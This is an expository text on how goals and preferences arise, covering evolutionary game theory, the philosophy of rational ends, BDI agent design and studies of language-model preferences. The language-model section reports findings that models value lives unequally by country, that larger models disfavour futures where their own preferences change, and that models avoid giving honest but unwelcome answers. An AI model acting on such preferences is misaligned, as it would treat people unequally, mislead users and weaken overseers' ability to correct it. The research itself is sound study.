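With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *homo moralis* has the following utilities.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Defect** | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

The lower left entry, for example, is (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1. Cooperating is better against a defector if κ is above 1/3 and against a cooperator if κ is above 1/2, so it is dominant if κ is above 1/2.

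This assumes that players must choose one move or the other. If they can randomise, the equilibrium probability of cooperating is (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) when this lies between 0 and 1, so cooperation begins at κ = 1/4 and becomes certain only at κ = 2/3. At κ = 0.6, for instance, a player whose partner always cooperates gets 3 from always cooperating, 2.6 from always defecting and 3.017 from cooperating with probability 5/6.

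An agent who strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes violates the independence condition of expected utility theory. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that their agents generally violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but point out that the agents still maximise a utility function. So selection can favour agents who are rational in the broad sense of maximising something but not in the stricter sense that most economists use.

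### Skyrms on correlated encounters

Brian Skyrms showed in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that correlation can sustain strictly dominated behaviour even when agents don't reason. In the earlier replicator-equation example, cooperation died out because cooperators and defectors were equally likely to meet a cooperator. Suppose instead that every agent meets its own type with probability 0.6 and otherwise meets someone at random. If half the population cooperates, 80 per cent of a cooperator's partners cooperate, so it earns 2.4 on average. Only 20 per cent of a defector's partners cooperate, so it earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

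In this game, cooperators eventually take over the whole population if the chance of being matched with one's own type in this way is above 1/2, although each cooperator would earn more by defecting against its actual partner. If the chance is between 1/3 and 1/2, some agents of each type survive.

Skyrms compared this with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which weights each outcome by how probable it is given that the agent performs the act. A person who cooperates because her cooperation is good evidence that her partner will cooperate faces the same objection as superrationality, that her choice doesn't change her partner's. The objection doesn't apply to selection, because cooperators do earn more on average as a result of whom they meet. It also doesn't apply to *Homo moralis*, which cooperates because it cares about what would happen if both did the same, and needs no false belief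 about its influence.

### Okasha on utility and fitness

Biologists often describe an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, just as economists describe a person as maximising utility. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines how far this parallel goes. Both quantities can rank an agent's options, and the same mathematics often works for both. But we can compare two organisms' fitness by counting their offspring, and we can't compare their utilities this way. An agent may also want things that have nothing to do with offspring.

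Evolution can favour a type whose members do not maximise their expected number of offspring. Skyrms's cooperators spread even though each could have more offspring by defecting against its actual partner. The same can happen when all members of a type face the same risk. Suppose one type of plant always leaves two surviving seeds, while another leaves four in a wet year and an average of half a seed in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second type averages 2.25 seeds per year. But all the plants face the same weather. Over one wet and one dry year, the first type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by only 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the first type takes over.

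If each plant's luck were independent of the others', half the plants of the second type would do well every year, so that type would multiply by 2.25 each year and take over. A single plant faces the same odds in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on its own number of seeds could rank the successful type higher both times. Whether evolution favours caution depends on whether others share the risk, and individual utility theory gives an agent no particular reason to care about that.

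### Looking for *homo moralis* in the laboratory

*Homo moralis* and an altruist are hard to tell apart if everyone does what their partners expect. Moral harvesters with κ = 1/2 and altruistic harvesters with *a* = 1/2 all take 3.43 when paired with their own kind. But if each knows that its partner will take 6, the moral harvester takes 3 and the altruist takes 1.5. An experimenter therefore has to see how people respond to different choices by their partners, or find out what people expect their partners to do.

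Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had people play a series of social dilemmas and estimated the weights in each person's utility function that best fitted their choices. The weights varied considerably between people. Using a statistical method that sorts people into a few types, they found that two or three types described the participants well. In their estimates, every type combined some Kantian concern (a positive κ) with a dislike of earning more than one's partner, a dislike of earning less, or both.

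The Kantian concern seems to be the more robust part of this finding, because it stayed positive across versions of the paper while the description of people's other motives changed. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger described one type that disliked inequality and another that was spiteful, and again both had a Kantian concern (a positive κ).

These estimates support the idea that something like κ·π(x, x) influences people, but they don't test whether κ equals r. To test that, researchers would also need to measure assortment in the encounters that shaped people's preferences. Experimenters usually match strangers at random, which makes r zero, so κ would also fall to zero if people's morality adapted to the laboratory. Alger and Weibull suggest that this might happen gradually during long sessions.

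Alger also reports a theoretical reason to expect mixed motives. She, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann studied populations divided into groups with limited migration between them, and found that the stable preferences over material payoffs combined self-interest, a Kantian concern, and either altruism or spite. This combination is closer to the experimental results than *homo moralis* alone.

But no utility function defined only over money can explain all behaviour. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if π is a monetary payoff, *homo moralis* can't explain some experimental results, such as the effect of the words "boosting" and "donating" on giving.

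### Where assortment comes from

Alger and Weibull treat the assortment *r* as fixed by the environment, and it can depend on details of family life. In their model, if a fraction *d* of couples separate after one child and each parent has another child with a new partner, *r* among siblings is 1/2 − *d*/4. If 40 per cent of couples separate, *r* is 0.4, compared with 0.5 if none do. If couples stay together but each child copies a parent with probability 0.8 and a random adult otherwise, *r* is 0.8²/2 = 0.32.

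People also choose whom to deal with, and their preferences influence that choice. Wang and Wu model this by assuming that two agents will leave their partners if they can both do better together. A fully altruistic harvester then does badly because it has no wish to leave a selfish partner who earns all 36. It cares only about the total, which would be the same with another altruist.

Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that can succeed when agents can see each other's preferences. Agents with the first kind insist on an efficient total, and then want the largest share of it they can get. Two such harvesters who were doing badly could leave their partners, pair up and earn 18 each. Agents with the second kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, care only about matches with their own type, and want the highest total in those matches.

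If agents can't see each other's preferences, only parochial preferences keep their advantage. An agent that wants a larger share may hesitate to leave a bad partner, because the new one may be an impostor who exploits it. A parochial agent gets nothing it values from such a partner, so it loses nothing by leaving. On this account, cooperation within a group may succeed because its members are indifferent to outsiders. In Wang and Wu's model, no fixed weighting of self-interest and efficiency succeeds in every game.

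Even with r fixed, evolution may not favour κ = r. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. The repaired result still fails if agents can use mixed equilibria or coordinate on unequal roles. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference, if one exists, leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The harvesting game avoids the problem of unequal roles because the two harvesters have a single, symmetric equilibrium for any κ below 1, and each takes 3 at κ = 1. But many cooperative tasks need people to take different roles.

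### How long selection takes

In these models, agents reach equilibrium quickly, while preferences change slowly. Assuming quick equilibrium is reasonable for a pair who fish together for years, but less so for strangers who meet once. Because preferences change slowly, they may also reflect conditions that no longer exist.

Suppose harvesters evolved among siblings, with κ = 1/2, and then began to meet strangers at random. They would still take 3.43 and earn 17.63 each. A selfish newcomer would take 4.29 against them and earn 18.37, so selfishness would spread and earnings would eventually fall to 16. Until then, inferring the current assortment from people's behaviour would give the wrong answer. Alger and Weibull add that people who deal with both relatives and strangers should evolve a separate degree of morality for each. This requires selection to have had time to act on both kinds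 of encounter.

A stability result also doesn't show how a population reached its present preferences. *Homo moralis* can resist rare newcomers once it is common, but it might not be able to spread when it is rare. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* argues that making predictions requires a model of how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time.

### Is it rational to have the preferences that selection favours?

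A harvester with κ = 1/2 is instrumentally rational when it takes 3.43. It could earn more by taking 4.29, but it doesn't care only about earnings. Selection is why it has these preferences, but that is no reason for it to change them or be pleased with them.

One could instead ask which preferences a selfish harvester would choose for itself. Suppose two selfish harvesters can each take a pill that makes them spiteful, with a weight of −1/3, and each will see whether the other took it. The table shows the first harvester's earnings.

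| | Second stays selfish | Second takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays selfish** | 16 | 12.96 |
| **First takes the pill** | 17.28 | 13.5 |

Taking the pill is better for each harvester whatever the other does, so both take it and earn 13.5 instead of 16. The choice of preferences has become another Prisoner's Dilemma. Judged by its original goal, each harvester is rational to acquire spite, and selection would favour spite too. But if they asked "What should we do?", neither would take the pill.

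## Where goals come from and whether they can be rational

The harvesters who considered the spite pill were choosing new preferences, but they judged the pill only by how much money it would earn them and never questioned that goal. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have a reason to want one thing rather than another, apart from its usefulness for getting something else the agent wants. Designers of artificial agents face a practical version of this problem, because a program needs a way to acquire goals and to decide when to drop them.

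### What Hume's view allows

The classic argument that goals can't be rational or irrational comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Reason deals with truth and falsehood, he argued, and a desire is neither true nor false. He allowed only two senses in which a desire can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the mistake lies in the judgement and not in the desire. He added that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

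Hume's view leaves more room for criticising goals than his example of the scratched finger suggests. Suppose one harvester wants to fish in a certain bay because it wrongly believes the bay is full of cod. A second wants to catch a species that is extinct. A third, whose partner takes 3, wants to take 4.5 and also to leave the partner with 18, but if it takes 4.5, the partner gets only 13.5. A follower of Hume can tell all three to change their goals, but can only tell the third which of its two goals to drop by asking which it wants more.

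The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a similar failure. Someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on it. Her attitudes don't fit together, and we can see this without knowing whether she needs any groceries. Philosophers call this kind of fit structural rationality and contrast it with substantive rationality, which means responding to the reasons one has. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may be perfectly coherent, but he seems to be ignoring strong reasons not to bet.

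Stephen Darwall argued in 1983 that having a goal doesn't by itself give a person a reason to take the means to it. In his example, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If Jo doesn't intend to use a cleaver, she is incoherent. But she could restore coherence just as well by giving up the murder, so it would be strange to conclude that she has a reason to use a cleaver.

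Some philosophers hold that rational action consists only in choosing suitable means to one's ends. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that, on this view, being moral is not always rational. Christine Korsgaard rejects the view. She argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. Suppose I intend to get on my bike but stay at home instead. If my end is simply whatever I most want, it seems that I wanted to stay at home more, so I was mistaken about my end and haven't failed to pursue it.

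Korsgaard is right that a desire is too weak to commit a person to anything, but an intention may be strong enough. The shopper intended to go to the shop, so by that standard she did fail, whether or not anything required her to want groceries.

### Goals that people satisfy by acquiring other goals

Reasoning about ends is more ordinary than the debate with Hume suggests. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams even thought that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. One of Williams's examples is a person who wants an entertaining evening and has to work out what would count as one. A concert would itself be the entertaining evening, not a means to it in the way that a bus is a means of getting to the concert.

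David Schmidtz went further in the 1990s by describing goals that we satisfy by acquiring new goals. He called them maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery. Suppose Maya wants a career she will care about. She tries nursing and boatbuilding, and finds that nursing holds her attention. After a few years she wants her patients to recover for their own sake, not so that she can have a career. Her original goal was satisfied when she acquired this new one, and it plays no further part in her work.

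Maya's choice of nursing was rational because it served a goal she already had, yet she cares about her patients for their own sake. Schmidtz therefore shows how someone can rationally choose what to want for its own sake, which Hume's view seemed to rule out.

A follower of Hume can accept all of this and still ask why Maya wanted a career. Schmidtz traces such goals back to a very general one, finding something to live for, and argues roughly that having something to live for helps satisfy even a bare desire to survive. This explanation still ends in a desire that Maya didn't choose. It also makes it easy for a goal to count as rational, since a career in fraud could hold her attention just as well as nursing.

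### Preferences that follow from reasons

Sen's rankings of rankings can represent Maya's wish to have different preferences, but not how her preferences change. The philosophers and economists Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a formal theory of such changes in 2013. On their account, every option has many properties, but only some motivate the agent at a given time. The agent has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and it prefers one option to another when the motivating properties of the first rank above those of the second.

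Suppose a harvester's partner takes 3, and the harvester is choosing between 3 and 4.5. For illustration, we can give 2 points to the property of earning the most and 3 points to the property of leaving equal shares. (The theory itself needs only a ranking, not points.)

| What motivates the harvester | Points for taking 3 | Points for taking 4.5 | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earning the most** | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
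| **Earning the most and equal shares** | 3 | 2 | 3 |

When the harvester begins to pay attention to equality, its preference reverses, although the points stay the same.

This may sound like Becker's claim that people's underlying preferences never change. But Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical assumption about which properties can motivate an agent together, a fixed ranking exists exactly when two conditions hold:

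- The agent is indifferent between any two options that have the same motivating properties.
- If a new property begins to motivate the agent, and neither of two options has it, the agent's preference between those options stays the same.

The second condition can fail. Suppose the harvester learns about dolphins and starts to care whether its fishing harms them, but harvesting either 3 or 4.5 harms none. If it still switches from 3 to 4.5, no fixed ranking can account for the change. However, an observer needs independent evidence of what motivates the harvester to run this test. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could always say that some other property began to matter at the same time.

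Dietrich and List's theory explains how preferences can follow from reasons, but it doesn't determine which reasons deserve attention. A harvester that stopped noticing its partner would become selfish by the same process. Judging whether such a change is an improvement requires a standard of relevance, which Hume said reason could not supply.

### Values that a person doesn't hold yet

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who want to value something but don't yet know what is valuable about it. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't fully explain why symphonies are worth hearing, because she is taking the class to learn this. For now she may need cruder incentives, such as a good grade or a promise of chocolate if she stays awake, but she regards these as stand-ins for a better reason that she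 hopes to understand later. Callard calls these stand-ins proleptic reasons because they anticipate the better one.

Callard uses this idea to answer a dilemma about self-creation. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed, but if they don't, the change seems arbitrary. Callard argues that the student's early efforts are attempts to meet a standard that only her later self will grasp properly. Similarly, a beginner's translation is an attempt at what a fluent speaker would write, and we judge it by the standard of the language rather than by the beginner's own idea of that standard.

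Callard's account fits learning to love music very well. It is harder to use to test whether a new value is good, because people who join a cult can also come to see their first clumsy efforts as steps towards a truth they now understand. The later self's approval can't show that the value is good, so the account has to assume that some values are worth acquiring whether or not anyone approves of them. Maya's maieutic goal didn't require this assumption.

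L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you can become a vampire, and all your friends have already done so and recommend it. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. You also expect the change to alter what you want, so your friends' enthusiasm may come from their new preferences. Paul argues that having a first child can be like this. If so, a person can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome, deciding how much she would value it and comparing expected utilities.

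The main reply is that a decision maker can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown quantity, an approach Richard Pettigrew has developed in most detail. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. She currently gives staying childless a utility of 6 and parenthood a utility of 2. After talking to parents who were once like her, she estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would come to value parenthood at 11 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at 1. The weighted average of these two future values is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.

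She still has to decide how much her present preferences should count against the ones she would acquire. If her present preferences have weight w and the acquired ones 1 − w, parenthood scores 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w. Staying childless scores 6, assuming her preferences would then stay the same. She should have the child if w is less than 1/3.

Pettigrew's reply deals well with ignorance, because people can make sensible estimates about experiences they haven't had. It is less convincing about the change in preferences. The calculation doesn't determine w, and Nora needs a common scale for the utilities of two selves, which is as hard to find as one for two people. Paul also objects that choosing this way lets statistics about others replace Nora's own point of view. Paul suggests that Nora instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

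Callard would question whether Nora makes a single choice. People can grow into parenthood over years by looking after other people's children and imagining their own, and they may care about being a parent well before the birth. This makes the change less abrupt, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide this week.

### Plans and commitments in artificial agents

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by writing down the agent's goals. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) distinguishes several ways to do so. An agent may maximise a utility function or learn from rewards. It may have obligations and prohibitions, and be free to act as it likes within those limits. A goal may also be something to maintain rather than achieve, such as an aircraft's altitude, so the agent's task never ends.

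The approach closest to the philosophy of goals is the belief–desire–intention architecture, or BDI. It builds on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. I can want to spend Tuesday in Paris and also want to spend it in Rome. But if I intend to spend it in Paris, several constraints apply:

- My intentions must be consistent with one another and with my beliefs, so I can't also intend to spend Tuesday in Rome.
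- I must sooner or later work out the means, such as a train ticket.
- I shouldn't reopen the question without good cause.

The last constraint suits agents with little time to think. Once I have decided to go on holiday to Paris, I can ignore cheap flights to Rome without comparing the two trips again.

According to Srinivasa and Deshmukh, a BDI program's beliefs are its information about its surroundings and other agents, and they may be false. Its desires are goals it would like to achieve, and its intentions are goals it has committed to by choosing a plan. The program usually takes its plans from a library written by people or another program. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, considers which desires it could pursue, commits to some of them, and carries out the next step of its plans.

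How firmly an agent should commit to a plan depends on its environment, as Gigerenzer would expect. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step, in a simulated world where opportunities appeared and disappeared. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed quickly.

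### Specific goals and interchangeable ones

In the panel report by Binmore and colleagues, Castelfranchi argues that an agent with specific goals reasons in a different direction from a utility maximiser. The maximiser starts with its resources, asks how to invest them most profitably, and will accept any goal with a high enough return. A goal-directed agent starts with a goal and asks how to achieve it.

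Suppose a warden sends a robot to find a missing walker, and a flood blocks the path. Finding the walker is worth 10, but the chance of success has fallen to 5 per cent, so carrying on has an expected value of 0.5. The robot could instead survey trees, which is worth 2. A maximiser choosing between these options surveys the trees. A goal-directed robot looks for another way to reach the walker. It doesn't consider surveying trees, because that isn't one of its current goals.

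A defender of the standard model will reply that the warden set the value of the walker too low. At 1,000, carrying on is worth 50, and the maximiser keeps looking too. Even then, the maximiser considers every profitable activity it knows of, while the goal-directed robot considers only ways of achieving the goals that its situation has activated. Castelfranchi thinks this narrow focus is usually an advantage, and not merely a result of limited memory or computing power. That seems plausible when most of the alternatives are irrelevant, but the robot will miss an excellent opportunity if nothing in its situation activates the right goal.

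### Adopting and inventing goals

Agents can also take on goals from one another. In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi distinguish several motives for doing so. I might help you move house because I care about you, because you will help me next month, or because we are going to live there together. In each case I adopt your goal, but my motive determines when I will drop it. If I am helping in exchange for a favour, I have no reason to continue once I learn that you will emigrate before you can return it.

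Norms can become goals in a similar way. In the BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and colleagues proposed in 2001, an agent has obligations as well as beliefs, intentions and desires. When an obligation conflicts with a desire, a "social" agent follows the obligation and a "selfish" agent follows the desire. A rule against fishing in a closed bay can therefore produce different goals in two agents that both want to fish there.

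The harvesting game can show the whole life of an adopted goal. Suppose a BDI program runs one of the two boats.

1. **Trigger.** The program expects its partner to take 4, so it also takes 4 and earns 16. The partner then proposes by radio that they take 3 each.
2. **Adoption.** The program accepts a request if it breaks no prohibition, seems achievable and promises at least as much money as the current plan. It believes that its partner keeps agreements, so it expects to earn 18. It forms the intention to take 3 for as long as its partner does.
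3. **Commitment.** The program then notices spare room in the hold. It could earn 20.25 by taking 4.5, but this conflicts with its intention, so it rejects the idea without calculating the gain.
4. **Revision.** The harbour scales show that the partner took 4.5, which left the program with 13.5. The program no longer believes that its partner keeps agreements, so it drops the intention. If it expects the partner to take 4.5 again, its best reply is (12 − 4.5)/2 = 3.75, which earns about 14.06.

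The program gave up its adopted goal for a good reason, but it never evaluated its original goal of earning money. A designer could add a procedure for revising that goal too, but would then have to specify what the procedure should aim at.

Programs that invent their own goals raise the same issue. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and other robotics researchers developed an approach in which a robot sets itself goals and practises those on which it is improving fastest. Suppose its success rate at pushing a ball has stayed at 90 per cent, its success rate at stacking blocks has risen from 20 to 35 per cent, and it always fails to open a door. It practises stacking, because it has stopped improving at pushing the ball and the door is too hard for now. The robot chose to stack blocks itself, but an engineer told it to look for goals on which it can improve. That instruction is much like Maya's goal of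 finding a career.

### Preferences that language models learn

Developers train a large language model on a huge amount of text and then adjust it with feedback. Any preferences it has come from this training, not from a list of goals that someone wrote into it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that these preferences are coherent enough to count as a value system.

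The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

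Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal distribution into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, for example, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the predicted probability is 84 per cent.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models' preferences formed cycles like the stamp collector's in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

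Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the utility of saving different numbers of people in different countries, and used them to calculate exchange rates between lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed a great deal, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist correction.

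"Utility Engineering" suggests that language models' preferences come mainly from their training text, because larger models from different companies had increasingly similar utilities. The paper also reports that retraining a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias. Developers can therefore revise such preferences, though the model does not revise them itself.

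### How much depends on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on a rating scale. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries reappeared without one.

This is a serious objection to saying that the model values some people's lives less than others', since a person forced to choose between two equal options will also pick one. But a tie-breaker should stop mattering when one option saves many more people, and an exchange rate of ten to one is large for a tie-breaker. *Randomness, Not Representation* averages ratings and doesn't calculate exchange rates, so it leaves this part of the original finding largely untested.

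Language models seem to have fairly stable priorities, but how much of one outcome they will trade for another also depends on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model traded four lives for one in one setting, a typical change would bring the rate to about ten for one, or to fewer than two.

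*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that when a language model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its rule for picking one is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of noisy utility maximisation. Some set of utilities will therefore fit its choice from any one menu, so a good fit is not surprising in itself. It is evidence of coherence only if the same utilities also fit the model's choices from other menus.

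Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a demanding test of this kind in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, twenty times each. A model that prefers saving a forest to some other outcome, for instance, should not become less likely to choose the forest when it gets larger. The models' choices followed this rule at all six steps between versions in 59.5 per cent of cases on average, counting each pairing of an outcome with a comparison statement as one case. The table shows how often this happened for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

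| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Nano (smallest)** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **Standard (largest)** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size, but the largest model wasn't the most consistent. When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare the seven versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so they could recognise the intended order.

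A model fails a case if even one extra choice out of twenty goes in the wrong direction, but a model that never chose the forest, whatever its size, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and on average its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Ajayi and colleagues also found that choices usually moved in the right direction overall, which suggests that the models' preferences are real but imprecise.

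Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Beyond Mimicry*. They offered eight models trade-offs involving matters such as shutdown, deletion and leisure time. The models' choices responded to the stakes in a meaningfully coherent way in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic, and 26 combinations showed no detectable trade-off.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

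A goal should affect what an agent does, not only how it answers a questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found them as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Other models judged the texts without knowing the prize.

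When a model wrote a text to win an outcome it had ranked highly, that text beat the one it wrote for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, because urging them to try hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse texts when the prize would fund something harmful. So they responded to some consequences, but not to the difference between outcomes they had ranked high and low. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the effect of the harmful prizes suggests that they took some notice of it.

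Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by having 20 models start work on whichever of two tasks they chose. The models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more than long versions of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the paper's conversion, a model would choose such a question only about 14 per cent of the time, other things being equal.

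Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the models' preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, companies presumably don't want models to shirk dull work. But the researchers couldn't compare the models with versions from before the final stages of training, so they can't tell where the preferences came from.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, as in the original study. This trend weakened when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured the option in the first or second position, and for occupational tasks it was no longer statistically significant. The claim that coherence grows with capability therefore has mixed support. That support also depends on how coherence is measured, because a model can avoid cycles among very different outcomes and still make mistakes about similar ones.

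These experiments support calling the models' dispositions preferences in the thin sense of revealed preference, but give less support to calling them goals in Bratman's sense. Choosing metaphors over sorting does not commit a model to a plan, and the experiments did not test whether a model would look for another way to reach metaphors if the first were blocked.

### Preferences as a description of human values

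Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the model to give the preferred kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach wrongly treats people's preferences as their values. People usually construct a preference from several values, such as honesty and kindness, and a ranking of answers doesn't record which ones. Two people may both prefer a gentle medical report, one because it is kinder and the other because it is easier to understand. A system that learned only their ranking could not predict what either would want if the gentle report were also misleading.

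Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that every pair of values can be measured on a single scale. If someone can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, modelling their values with a utility function means either making up an exact exchange rate or treating the two careers as equal. But the careers aren't equal if a slightly higher salary for the doctor would still leave the person unable to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even perfectly consistent preferences may be unacceptable.

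"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that designers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards. A good teacher, for example, doesn't just give students what they prefer. If Callard's music student used a program that matched her current tastes, it might never play her a symphony. A program with a teacher's role would have a reason to play one and explain what to listen for.

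The proposal is a good answer to the claim that alignment requires only satisfying preferences. It is harder to apply when people disagree about the role. Some parents want a teacher to broaden their children's tastes and others want the teacher to leave those tastes alone, so negotiators would have to find out how strongly each side held its view. Preferences would then still be part of the evidence for what the system should pursue, though they would no longer define it.

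## Choosing a notion of rationality for simulated and artificial societies

Anyone who builds a society of agents, whether to study people or to make programs work together, has to give each agent a way of choosing what to do. The method they pick also determines which results will look puzzling. Boschetti points out in *Rationality, complexity and self-organisation* that modellers usually assume selfish maximisers by default and then ask how cooperation could arise. If cooperative agents were the default, modellers would have to explain competition instead.

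Boschetti compares several simple games to see whether one default could work for all of them. He counts an agent as rational if it has a purpose and acts consistently with it. This definition doesn't specify what the purpose should be or which rule the agent should follow.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the minority game

His first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma about a swap. Two agents each own an object they value at $1, and each values the other's object at $2. They agree to exchange sealed boxes, but either can send an empty one. If both are honest, each ends up with an object worth $2. If only one cheats, it ends up with both objects, worth $3 to it, and the other has nothing. If both cheat, each keeps its own object, worth $1.

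Like Hofstadter, Boschetti argues from the players' symmetry that rational agents should be honest. Cheating pays $3 instead of $2 against an honest partner and $1 instead of nothing against a cheat, so he is wrong to call it a gamble that the other player has made a mistake. Even so, two agents who both accept his argument get $2 each, instead of the $1 each they would get if both cheated.

Reasoning from symmetry works less well in the minority game. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two places, such as two fishing grounds, and those in the less crowded place win a point. The game is a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide each night whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. As *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains, they can't all predict the attendance correctly, because if everyone expects an empty bar, everyone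 goes and the bar is full.

Agents in identical positions can each choose between the two places by tossing a fair coin. With three agents, all three choose the same place a quarter of the time, and nobody wins. Otherwise one agent is alone and wins, so each agent wins a quarter of the time. If they took turns being alone, someone would win every round, and each would win a third of the time. No agent can do better by being the only one to stop tossing a coin, because both places are equally good when the other two choose at random. As in the harvesting game, every agent can be making a best reply while all of them do worse than they could.

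Researchers usually have the agents try to outguess each other instead. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, each agent gets a few strategies at random, and each strategy uses the last few results to predict which side will be in the minority next. If a strategy looks at the last three results, there are eight possible histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. The agent always uses whichever of its strategies would have scored best so far.

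How well this works depends on how varied the strategies are. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* (Manuca, Li and colleagues) shows that the agents do badly as a group under some conditions and coordinate well under others, although none is trying to coordinate. They do best when the dimension of the strategy space, a measure of its variety, is roughly equal to the number of agents.

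### How the best rule changes with the resource

In Boschetti's version of the minority game, the two places hold a limited resource. The best rule depends on how the amount of the resource compares with the agents' harvest potential, the most they could take in total if it never ran out.

| Amount of resource | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Far below the harvest potential** | Agents overexploit the resource wherever they go |
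| **Somewhat below it** | Agents do best by trying to outguess each other |
| **Slightly above it** | Agents do best by trying to add to the group's catch |
| **Far above it** | It hardly matters where agents go |

A small example, which isn't Boschetti's, suggests why the best rule changes between the middle two rows. Suppose 100 boats can each catch one tonne, and each of two fishing grounds holds 40 tonnes. If 45 boats go to one ground and 55 to the other, they catch all 80 tonnes, and no single boat makes a difference to the total. A boat that tries to add to the group's catch therefore has no reason to prefer either ground. Suppose instead that each ground holds 60 tonnes, and 70 boats go to the first and 30 to the second. A boat at the first ground adds nothing, but it would add a tonne at the second, so it has a reason to move.

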